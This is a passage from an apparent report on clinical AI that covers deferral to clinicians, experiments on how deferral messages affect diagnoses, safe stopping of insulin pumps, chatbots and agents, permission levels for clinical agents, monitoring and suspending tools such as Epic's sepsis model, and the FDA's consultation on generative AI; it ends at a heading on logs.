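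All these results came from old images and recorded readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Radiologists who receive only the deferred mammograms may read them differently. Some evidence from real screening now supports a simpler rule, in which AI clears the low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists in a prospective study read about a third of the examinations. The programme found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, whereas CoDoC reduced recalls in simulation.

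### Adding a third choice

A system that defers must also choose whether to show the person its own answer. AI advice helps radiologists with some findings and misleads them on others. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) therefore trained systems to choose among three options for each possible finding on a chest X-ray: the AI answers alone, a radiologist answers without help, or a radiologist answers after seeing the AI's advice.

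Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists read with and without AI advice. Because different radiologists read different images, the researchers pooled their opinions and treated them as one radiologist's. They used the 14 findings for which AI results were available, left the AI unchanged, and trained only the part that chooses whether the AI or the radiologist answers. They repeated each experiment on 20 random divisions of the data.

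They also used two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. These contain real readings by unaided radiologists but none made with AI advice, so the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the advised radiologists' answers.

| Who answers | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
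| Best system with two choices (AI or unaided radiologist) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best system with all three choices | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, the three-way system cut errors from 7.7% to 2.5% of findings, or from about one error per X-ray to about one in every three X-rays, while deferring 38.2% of cases. The two-way system did no better than the AI alone, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. On 324 images, a simple neural network also outperformed one trained with a formal learning-to-defer loss, despite that loss's sound mathematical guarantee.

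The details suggest that the system learned a simple rule based on the type of finding, rather than learning which patients are difficult. It reached the same 97.5% when given only the name of the finding, without any information about the X-ray or the AI's answer. Such a rule works like a fixed table that might send every possible fracture to the AI and every possible pneumonia to a radiologist. This could be useful, and staff could easily check it. But if the table sends even one finding to a radiologist, the radiologist has to open every X-ray, so deferring 38.2% of cases would not reduce the number of X-rays to read by 61.8%.

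As with OmniMed-Jev's X-ray results, a system can be highly accurate and still miss a lot of disease, and the paper does not report how much this one missed. The study also uses a pooled radiologist, whereas a hospital has to defer to a particular person, whose strengths may differ from the average. Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used recorded readings of mammograms, though it learned only from the confidence score. The third choice gives the study a stronger claim to originality.

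### When the queue is long

A deferral rule can require more human time than a hospital has. Suppose a tool handles 200 cases a day and defers 60 of them, but doctors can review only 40. After five days, 100 patients are waiting. The hospital can hire more doctors, let the queue grow, or have the tool answer cases it would otherwise defer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deferral rule that accounts for the expert's queue. The system defers only if the expected loss from its own error is greater than the loss from deferring, which combines the expert's time and the extra delay for later cases. Its confidence in its answer therefore usually has to be lower before it defers to a busy expert.

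In the earlier example, a long queue might raise the penalty for a referral from 0.5 to 0.9. The system would then answer "well" below 4.5% and "ill" above 10%. It would put the woman with a 4% risk in the slow queue, though it would have referred her on a quiet evening. This may do the least harm across all the patients that evening, because each referral delays somebody else. But it makes the tool less cautious whenever the hospital is short of staff, and her record would show only "not urgent". The hospital should record the threshold used for each patient, and managers should have to explain why it changed.

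Deferral also affects what a system can learn. In Saketos and colleagues' model, an expert's review reveals the correct answer for a deferred case, but nobody checks the cases the system answers. If a few lucky results make a type of case look safe, the system may stop deferring it and never discover the mistake. Their method assumes the worst plausible accuracy for each level of confidence until it has enough reviews, so it defers more at first. They tested it on mathematics problems and medical exam questions and assumed that experts are always right. A hospital could protect itself more simply by also reviewing a random sample of answered cases, as the Utah agreement requires for prescription renewals.

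### Whose cases the system defers

Systems tend to defer the kinds of case they saw least often in training. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer 10% of all cases, each method deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

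This is partly good, because people with a serious condition were more likely to get a doctor's attention. But the system still answered more than half of the collapsed-lung cases by itself. A separate experiment in the same paper found that the mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately people judge them.

The same tendency can affect groups of patients. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority that the training data barely covered. The system defers 135 of the 900 others (15%) and 65 of the 100 (65%). Its overall coverage of 80% looks efficient, but most of the minority have to wait for a doctor. They may get better care than everyone else if the doctor can see them within minutes, but if the wait is three weeks, they get slower service because of a gap in the training data.

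Requiring equal rates of deferral across patient groups would be a poor remedy, because the system would have to answer more of the cases it is worst at. In CoDoC's breast-screening test, the AI alone wrongly recalled more women over 70 than the first reader did, so CoDoC deferred more of them. It recovered much of the lost accuracy but still did not outperform the reader on false alarms for this group. It is more dangerous for a system to be confidently wrong about a group and rarely defer its members. Hospitals should therefore measure coverage, errors and waiting times for each group, and put extra staff where deferral causes the longest delays.

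### When the expert's skill changes

Learning to defer relies on an estimate of how accurate the human is, and that estimate can go out of date within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, false alarms rose from 173 to 283. A system that had learned only the radiologists' average accuracy would defer too few cases to them in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

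Mou and colleagues use a deferral rule that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, so that it can send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. In their tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a rule that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although those for photographs were modelled on the changing accuracy of real people.

The method works best if the system quickly gets feedback on whether each answer was right. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take years to appear, so the system could not detect during a shift that a radiologist was missing more of them. A hospital could estimate the effect of fatigue from older cases and adjust the rule by time of day, but it should first consider giving the radiologist a break. Otherwise, the software would compensate for an exhausting shift by letting the AI decide more cases alone.

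Slower changes, such as a gradual loss of skill, may matter more. If detection fell at the Polish colonoscopy centres because doctors lost skill, then doctors can get worse at a task after AI takes over part of it. A deferral system trained on their earlier performance would keep sending them cases that they no longer handle as well. Retraining it on newer results would correct its estimate of their performance, but it would then defer less, and the doctors would get even less practice. To avoid this, a hospital could give doctors some cases that the system could have answered, accepting the extra time this takes so that they stay competent to handle the cases it defers.

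## What practitioners do with the cases a system defers

Most studies of deferral estimate its benefits by simulation. Researchers take cases that practitioners decided without AI, let a system answer some of them, and use the original human decisions for the rest. They therefore assume that practitioners decide deferred cases just as they would have without AI.

Suppose a system answers 700 of 1,000 cases with 98% accuracy, and people decide the other 300 with 85% accuracy. Together they get 941 cases right (686 + 255), or 94.1%. If people's accuracy falls to 75% when they know that the system deferred, the total drops to 91.1%, and errors rise by half, from 59 to 89, although the system's performance has not changed. If the system would have been right about 78% of the deferred cases, deferring them improves overall accuracy when people get 85% right but reduces it when they get 75% right.

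The breast-screening simulation *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* made this assumption by reusing decisions that radiologists had recorded without AI support. So did the tests of CoDoC. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated how emergency doctors respond to advice. The simulated doctors always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and they accepted a fifth of other warnings. But when the system hid a prediction, the simulation used the real doctor's recorded decision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hiding predictions from real clinicians might affect their trust and decisions.

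### The Michigan experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption at the University of Michigan. They recruited 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in nine US states, and asked them to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes, with their standard treatments, are pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (steroids). A patient can have any combination of these causes or none.

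Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. They had no AI for the first three. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. It made 135 predictions across the study's 45 cases, and the researchers picked out 28, nearly all of them wrong. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of those 28 predictions, next to the AI's scores for the remaining causes.

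These are the results for the conditions that the 28 predictions concerned:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, when the patient needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, when the patient did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments probably isn't. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more would have gone without it than without AI.

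An earlier version of the paper gave accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, which would be almost a full recovery. The rise of about a third in missed treatments is the firmer result because it appears in both versions.

The tool may still have done more good than harm overall. On the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group that received deferrals. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement, and could easily overlook the patients who missed treatment after a deferral.

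The comparison with no AI has a weakness, because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians may have been more tired or hurried by the later cases. Missed treatments rose about as much in the group that saw every prediction. But tiredness alone would not explain why unneeded treatments rose in one group and not the other.

Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed to handle deferrals better. Among the 181 who had not used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI deferred. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its starting level of 61%. Experience may teach people what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included more men and more doctors, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Longer medical training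 did not clearly help, since missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 percentage points among both doctors and non-doctors.

The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could choose the 28 predictions by hand and study the effect of the message separately from the faults of any particular deferral rule. A hospital does not know the diagnoses in advance, so its system has to rely on signs of uncertainty. It will withhold some good predictions and show some bad ones, which can do the kind of harm that Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. Real deferrals would also include more patients who are hard for anyone to diagnose, so the accuracy figures from Michigan are a poor guide to how well a hospital's own staff would diagnose deferred cases.

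### Telling people that the AI deferred

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message can help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred on, chosen so that the AI's prediction was right for half of them. People saw no message with 20 of the photographs. With the rest, they saw that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

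| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the deferral as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because the analysis did not include how long people spent on each photograph.

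The evidence about why the predictions did harm is better. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. The photographs it got wrong also confused people, and seeing its prediction on those lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. A deferral rule selects cases like these, in which people are unsure and a wrong suggestion can easily sway them.

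Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts, and a later experiment supports their caution. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI handed people the photographs they were predicted to identify more reliably than it could. People who were told this got 84.5% right, and those who weren't got 83.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group, which received a random selection of photographs, got 67.1%, so accuracy depended on which photographs people received.

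Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to self-efficacy, or people's confidence in their ability to do the task. But they measured it after people had finished, so participants who received photographs that suited them may have felt confident because the task had gone well.

Showing people a prediction the AI is unsure of is not always harmful. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an AI judged whether statements were true when it was confident, and people judged the rest. Predicted overall accuracy was 75.1% if people saw the AI's estimate for the remaining statements and 74.8% if they didn't. A second experiment with new participants found no detectable difference between the two. These participants saw a calibrated probability, such as 55%, which made the AI's doubt visible, whereas those in the Serengeti experiment saw only a prediction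 that an animal was or wasn't there.

Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, passing doubtful statements to people would barely improve on letting the AI judge everything. Their participants were neither professional fact-checkers nor care practitioners, but deferral in care could lose its value in the same way.

### Why clinicians may have missed more

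One explanation for the Michigan result is that clinicians take the AI's silence to mean it found nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes omission errors, in which a practitioner fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. The Michigan diagnoses fit this explanation. When the AI deferred, clinicians missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, but wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 28%. Carelessness should have increased both kinds of error. Clinicians seem instead to have become less inclined to diagnose a condition, although either change could be due to chance.

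Before the first deferral, however, these clinicians had to pick the correct meaning of the message from three options, and could not continue until they chose the one saying that the tool was giving no opinion either way. They may have found it harder to keep that meaning in mind several patients later.

Another possible explanation is the influence of the predictions that remained visible. A clinician who sees a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia already has a plausible cause for the patient's breathlessness, and may stop looking for a second one. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely because it comes to mind easily. This bias would also help explain why deferral messages did no harm in the photograph experiments, where each image raised only one question. Researchers could test the idea by withholding all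 three predictions for some patients. If clinicians still missed more treatments, the visible scores would not be the main cause.

Some clinicians may also have been reluctant to treat a condition they were unsure about. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. In a hospital they could order another test and start treatment an hour later, but the survey offered only a choice of treatments, so some of the patients counted as missed might in practice have been treated after a delay.

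A missing prediction can be ambiguous in real care as well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study of more than 460,000 women, in which the AI marked mammograms as confidently normal or confidently suspicious and gave no prediction when it was unsure. An unmarked mammogram therefore indicated doubt rather than a normal result. The 119 radiologists learned how to interpret the AI's recommendations before they started seeing them, but overall rates of cancer detection and recall cannot show how carefully they read the unmarked mammograms.

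### Designing the handover

Hiding a doubtful prediction is the best-tested choice. It improved accuracy in the Serengeti experiment, made no difference in fact-checking, and prevented unnecessary treatments in Michigan, so it is a reasonable default.

Hiding one prediction while showing related ones is riskier, but nobody has compared the alternatives in these experiments. The software could withhold all three scores whenever one is unreliable, though clinicians would then lose the advice that improved their other decisions. It would probably be better to ask clinicians for their judgement on pneumonia before revealing the scores for heart failure and COPD, so that they have to consider pneumonia without a ready explanation on the screen.

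A message that gives the reason for the deferral would be more useful than "the model defers to you", because different reasons call for different actions. If the X-ray is blurred, someone should repeat it. If a blood test is missing, the clinician can order it. If the patient is a child and the tool was built for adults, staff should ignore its other scores for that child too. None of the four experiments tested such messages.

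The message could also include the outcomes of earlier patients whose cases the tool deferred. Suppose a chest-pain tool sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are having heart attacks. It clears 800 patients, of whom 4 are having heart attacks. It flags 50, of whom 30 are, and defers the other 150, of whom 16 are. About one in nine deferred patients is therefore having a heart attack, about twice the rate among all patients. It would be a dangerous mistake for a doctor to take the deferral as reassurance. Deciding as if there were no AI would also mean ignoring useful information, so neutral deferral is the wrong goal in this case.

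The handover also needs a named recipient. The clinicians in Michigan already had the case in front of them, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a deferral goes to a shared list and everyone assumes a colleague has taken it. In the example at the start of this section, if 15 of the 300 deferred cases went unread and counted as errors, overall accuracy would fall from 94.1% to 92.8%, even if people decided the rest as accurately as before. A deferral could work like a nurse's handoff, with a deadline for accepting the case and a second person who receives it if the first doesn't respond. The record should show who accepted the case, when they accepted it, and what message and scores they saw. These steps are ordinary good practice, but these experiments did not test them.

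Staff also need more time for each deferred case, because the system has already removed the easy ones. Suppose 70 of 100 cases take four minutes each and 30 take twelve, an average of 6.4 minutes. If the system answers the 70 easy cases and managers still allow 6.4 minutes for each of the other 30, staff get 192 minutes for work that needs 360. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain the statement was true than when the AI was completely unsure, so they do give doubtful cases more time when they can. The typical Michigan participant spent about 20 minutes on the survey, or roughly two minutes per patient. Neither experiment varied the time available, so neither shows how much extra time would prevent the missed treatments.

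A hospital could test some of these choices by randomly showing staff one of two deferral messages and comparing how often they missed a needed treatment. To detect a difference as large as that between 31% and 42%, it would need about 300 patients who needed treatment in each group. A large emergency department might see that many within months, but a small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

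## Stopping a system during a task and withdrawing it from use

When something goes wrong, a system may have to stop partway through a task, such as delivering insulin, questioning a patient or placing orders. This differs from deferring, which happens before the system gives an answer. A hospital may also have to withdraw a tool from use for everyone. Stopping or withdrawing a system can harm patients if nobody has planned what happens next.

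### Halting partway through a task

A trigger, such as a missing reading or a dangerous symptom, stops the system during a task. The system then enters a safe state, the condition least likely to harm the patient until somebody takes control. It sends an alert, and a named person accepts the task, as with a deferred case.

The safe state is usually hard to choose. A program that drafts letters can stop, but a ventilator can't. Automated insulin delivery falls between the two. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need a constant supply. A sensor under the skin estimates their glucose about every five minutes, and software adjusts the dose from a pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures and unconsciousness within hours, while too little leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

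Suppose the pump normally gives a woman 0.8 units an hour overnight, but the software has raised this to 2.4 after a late dinner. Her sensor fails at 2 a.m. and she sleeps until six.

| What the pump does | Insulin in four hours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last rate | 9.6 units | Up to 6.4 units too many. If each unit lowers her glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the excess could lower it by 16 mmol/L, which could kill her. |
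| Stops | None | Her glucose and blood acids rise. Pumps contain only fast-acting insulin, so little remains in her body by morning. |
| Returns to her usual rate | 3.2 units | Her glucose probably stays too high, but it changes slowly. |

Commercial pumps do something close to the last of these. After about 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 compares the user's programmed rate with its own recent average and gives the lower of the two. This errs towards high glucose, which usually does harm more slowly than low glucose and so leaves time for an alarm to wake someone. The alarm sounds after about an hour. The user, or a parent if the user is a young child, then takes over by checking glucose with a finger prick and replacing the sensor.

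A wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one, because the software keeps using it to adjust the dose. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were giving falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. A pump that received such readings would give too little insulin, and a trigger for missing data would not detect the fault. The Omnipod 5 partly protects against this with an alarm that sounds when the pump has given no insulin, or the maximum, for too long. Other systems that act repeatedly on a patient need a similar check on their own behaviour, since their inputs can look normal and still be wrong.

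### Conversations that have to end in a referral

A chatbot that talks to patients needs limits on its scope and a list of warning signs that require a referral, such as chest pain, weakness on one side of the body and plans for suicide. Its scope might allow it to take a medical history but not to name a diagnosis. A developer can write this limit into the chatbot's instructions, but it is safer to have separate software check each reply before the patient sees it.

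Ending the conversation is a poor safe state. A patient who has just typed that they took an overdose should see how to get emergency help, and a member of staff should join the conversation or call them. The staff member needs the patient's location and the transcript, so that the patient doesn't have to repeat what they have already said.

Triggers that depend on alarming words will miss some emergencies, because patients may describe a heart attack as indigestion, and the models that Handler and colleagues tested were least cautious when a problem sounded mild. A developer can reduce this risk by making the chatbot ask everyone with chest or stomach discomfort the same questions about breathlessness, sweating and pain in the arm or jaw. If the patient doesn't answer a question, the chatbot should refer the case instead of treating the missing answer as a "no".

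### Google's guardrailed AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers tested g-AMIE, a version of their experimental medical chatbot AMIE that may not give individual medical advice. It takes the patient's history by text, and a separate component checks its replies for such advice. It then writes a summary with possible diagnoses, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews and edits these, and decides what to tell the patient.

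In a randomised study of 60 simulated consultations with actors, the researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians. Both groups worked by text under the same restrictions and passed their cases to an overseeing physician. The overseers strongly preferred working with g-AMIE. It followed the restrictions accurately, and it took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group. The final decisions were also better.

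The comparison gives the software an advantage, because clinicians don't normally work this way. A doctor who suspects a chest infection usually says so and watches how the patient reacts. According to the paper, the study design doesn't replicate existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can stay within a limit and still collect enough for a physician to decide than it is of how chatbots compare with clinicians. But the overseer sees mainly what the chatbot has gathered, as in the Utah pilot, and may see it hours later. That delay would be acceptable for a rash but not for chest pain, so emergencies need to bypass the overseer's queue.

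Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have since tried AMIE with real patients. In a feasibility study published in 2026, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It took their histories and, under a looser limit than g-AMIE's, suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. These included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, though doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

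Human supervisors watched all 100 conversations live, ready to stop any that met predefined safety criteria, but never needed to. With so few conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 3%. A clinic couldn't afford to have a supervisor watch every conversation, and the study doesn't show how well an automatic trigger would replace them.

### Permissions for agents

Agents that order tests or prescribe drugs need limits on what they do as well as on what they write. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of authority. Here they are applied to a patient with a urinary infection:

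| Level | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Display the guideline on antibiotics. |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend a particular antibiotic for this patient. |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription and send it once a practitioner has approved it. |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Send the prescription itself, within set limits. |
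| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment over time and change it as results arrive. |

The level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, so an agent could have A3 permission to order a urine test but only A2 permission to prescribe. The step from A2 to A3 matters most for accountability, because from A3 upwards nobody approves the individual case before the software acts.

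Liu and Liu want each hospital to record an agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", similar to the scope of practice that defines what a nurse or paramedic may do. An "autonomy safety case" would set out the evidence for granting that authority and the remaining risks. If an operating condition is not met, the software withholds the action, drops to a lower level of autonomy or suspends itself.

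Dropping a level can be better than stopping. If an agent that renews prescriptions loses its connection to the laboratory system, it could prepare the renewals for a doctor to approve. But the renewals would pile up unless the hospital had a doctor with time to read them. The proposal is also untested, and it calls for independent evaluation of whether people would classify the same action alike, how much work the scheme would create and how it would affect care.

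Approval is most valuable just before an action that staff can't easily undo. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres, warns that agents' failures are harder to trace and more likely to cause further harm before anyone notices. The newsletter AI Health Pulse says an agent may book a follow-up visit, which it calls reversible and low-harm, but should not change a clinical record by itself.

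Whether an action is reversible also depends on timing. A doctor can cancel a prescription until the patient takes the first tablet. An appointment in six weeks is easy to change, but the delay can do serious harm if the patient needed to be seen tomorrow and nobody notices. A hospital could hold an agent's orders for half an hour to give a pharmacist time to stop a mistake, but it would have to exempt urgent treatment.

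Some tasks become dangerous if an agent stops between two steps. For example, an agent might be switching a patient with a blood clot in the lung from a heparin drip to apixaban tablets. If it cancels the heparin and then loses its connection, the patient gets neither drug. The agent should therefore submit both orders together for approval, and the heparin should continue until the hospital's system has accepted the change.

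### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association published a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, its main principle is that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions. According to Bruce, the association also intends the questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure.

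An agent must keep performing well, so it could lose a permission it once earned. It is also best to consider its performance together with which patients it will treat and who will be accountable. Evidence that an agent safely renews blood pressure tablets for stable adults doesn't justify letting it treat pregnant women, who can't take some of those tablets. If nobody will agree to be accountable for a task, the hospital has a good reason not to give it to the agent.

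A hospital that adopts the framework has to turn its answers into settings. For one drug, a permission might read: "Renew for up to 90 days in adults under 75 with a normal kidney test in the past year, at most 40 renewals a day." It would also name the doctor who is accountable for the results. The daily maximum limits the damage from an unforeseen fault, because an agent that goes wrong on Friday night can affect only 40 patients by midnight instead of 4,000.

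### Epic's sepsis model

A tool can fail after release even if nobody changes its code, because its performance depends on the patients, the records and how staff work. The best-known example is a model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

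The model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's definition relied partly on billing codes and on the treatment doctors had ordered, so its model may have learned to recognise when a doctor already suspected an infection. A later Michigan study supports this. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used its scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A tool with this fault can look accurate when tested on old records but give doctors very little new information.

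When the pandemic began in early 2020, the model's daily alerts rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. Michigan's AI committee switched the alerts off in April 2020. It could act quickly because it was already in place and had the authority to stop them.

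Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Newer tools from other companies appear to do better. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of the same guide for academic medical centres, describes a sepsis platform at the Cleveland Clinic that found 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The chapter attributes these results to rigorous testing before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards. But the figures come from the clinic, and finding more cases doesn't prove that more patients survived.

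### What to measure, and when to suspend a tool

A hospital can monitor some measures on the same day, while others take weeks:

- **Inputs.** If the share of patients with no recorded blood pressure jumps from 2% to 30%, someone may have changed a form or broken a connection.
- **Outputs.** A sudden change in the number of alerts can reveal a problem before anyone knows which alerts were wrong.
- **Staff responses.** A rise in overrides may mean that the tool has got worse, or that staff have stopped reading its warnings.
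- **Outcomes.** Missed cases, false alarms and calibration are the best evidence, but staff must first find out what was wrong with each patient.

The hospital should break down each measure by sex, age and ethnicity.

Suppose a hospital uses the chest-pain tool on 200 patients a week. The tool should rate about 47 of them "urgent", and that number would normally vary by chance between 29 and 65. If the tool rates 75 as urgent in a week, staff should investigate that day, though the cause may be ordinary, such as a flu outbreak.

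A rise in missed heart attacks takes longer to detect. The hospital would see about 130 heart attacks in three months, and a tool that catches 90% would miss about 13 of them. The hospital might decide to suspend the tool if it misses 22 or more in that time. A tool that still caught 90% would miss that many by chance in only about 1% of three-month periods, while one that had fallen to 80% would do so in about 83%. By the end of the three months, though, such a tool would have missed around 13 more patients than usual. Some errors, such as mixing up two patients' records or misreading the units of a blood test, should therefore trigger an immediate suspension.

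The right threshold depends on how well staff would do without the tool. If nurses alone would miss 26 of the 130 heart attacks, suspending a tool that misses 22 would leave four more people without prompt treatment. The hospital can estimate this before launch by running the tool silently, so that it rates every patient but shows nobody the ratings. Silent running is also the safest way to test a repaired tool before switching it back on.

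A tool that prevents harm can look worse in these figures than it is. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as false. The hospital could avoid this by having experts review a sample of alerts without seeing the final diagnosis.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale. The paper is not guidance and creates no new duties. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that it contains 26 questions about risk, testing, monitoring and agents. According to the law firm Katten, the paper would base requirements on a device's clinical significance and its autonomy. A tool that advises on cancer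 treatment could then need close attention because of its clinical significance, and an agent that reorders skin cream could need it because of its autonomy.

The paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device maker builds its product. Another company usually owns this model. If that company updates it, a chatbot that used to refer patients with chest pain might start reassuring them, even though the device maker has changed nothing. The maker can ask for a fixed version and rerun its safety tests whenever the version changes.

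The maker has to run each test many times because the replies vary. If a dangerous reply appears once in 50 attempts on average, a single attempt will miss it 98% of the time. With 150 attempts, the maker has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 people and organisations responded, and that their advice conflicted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked the FDA to refine them, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The AMA also called for risk-based oversight. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so any new rules would come too late for the general-purpose chatbots that practitioners and patients already use. Hospitals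 have to monitor these chatbots themselves for now.

### Who may switch a tool off

The AMA advises care organisations to settle who is accountable before they introduce AI, starting with an executive. An executive may be unavailable when a tool fails at night, so any practitioner should be able to stop it for their own patient, and the senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to stop it for the whole ward. Restarting it should require more people, because whoever restarts it needs to know what went wrong. In England, NHS standards require hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer for their health software, and that person could lead the decision to restart.

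The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a means of stopping them safely, but a stop button is of little use if the hospital can't manage without the tool. Suppose one nurse can triage 15 patients an hour with the chest-pain tool and 10 without it, and 12 arrive each hour. With the tool off, the queue grows by two patients an hour, so after four hours eight people are waiting, and one of them may be having a heart attack. The hospital needs a second nurse on call, a paper triage form that staff have used before, and a simple rule for the first hour, such as a heart tracing for everyone with chest pain.

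Staff also have to practise working without the tool, because they may have lost skills while using it, as doctors may have done at the Polish colonoscopy centres. A planned morning without it every month or two would show how long the queue gets and which steps staff have forgotten. This takes some time, but the hospital can choose a quiet day and have extra staff present, which it can't do in a real failure.

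When a tool has given wrong answers, the hospital also has to find the patients affected. If the chest-pain tool misread blood pressures for nine days before anyone noticed, someone has to find every patient it rated "not urgent" in that period and contact those at risk.

### Logs and incident reports

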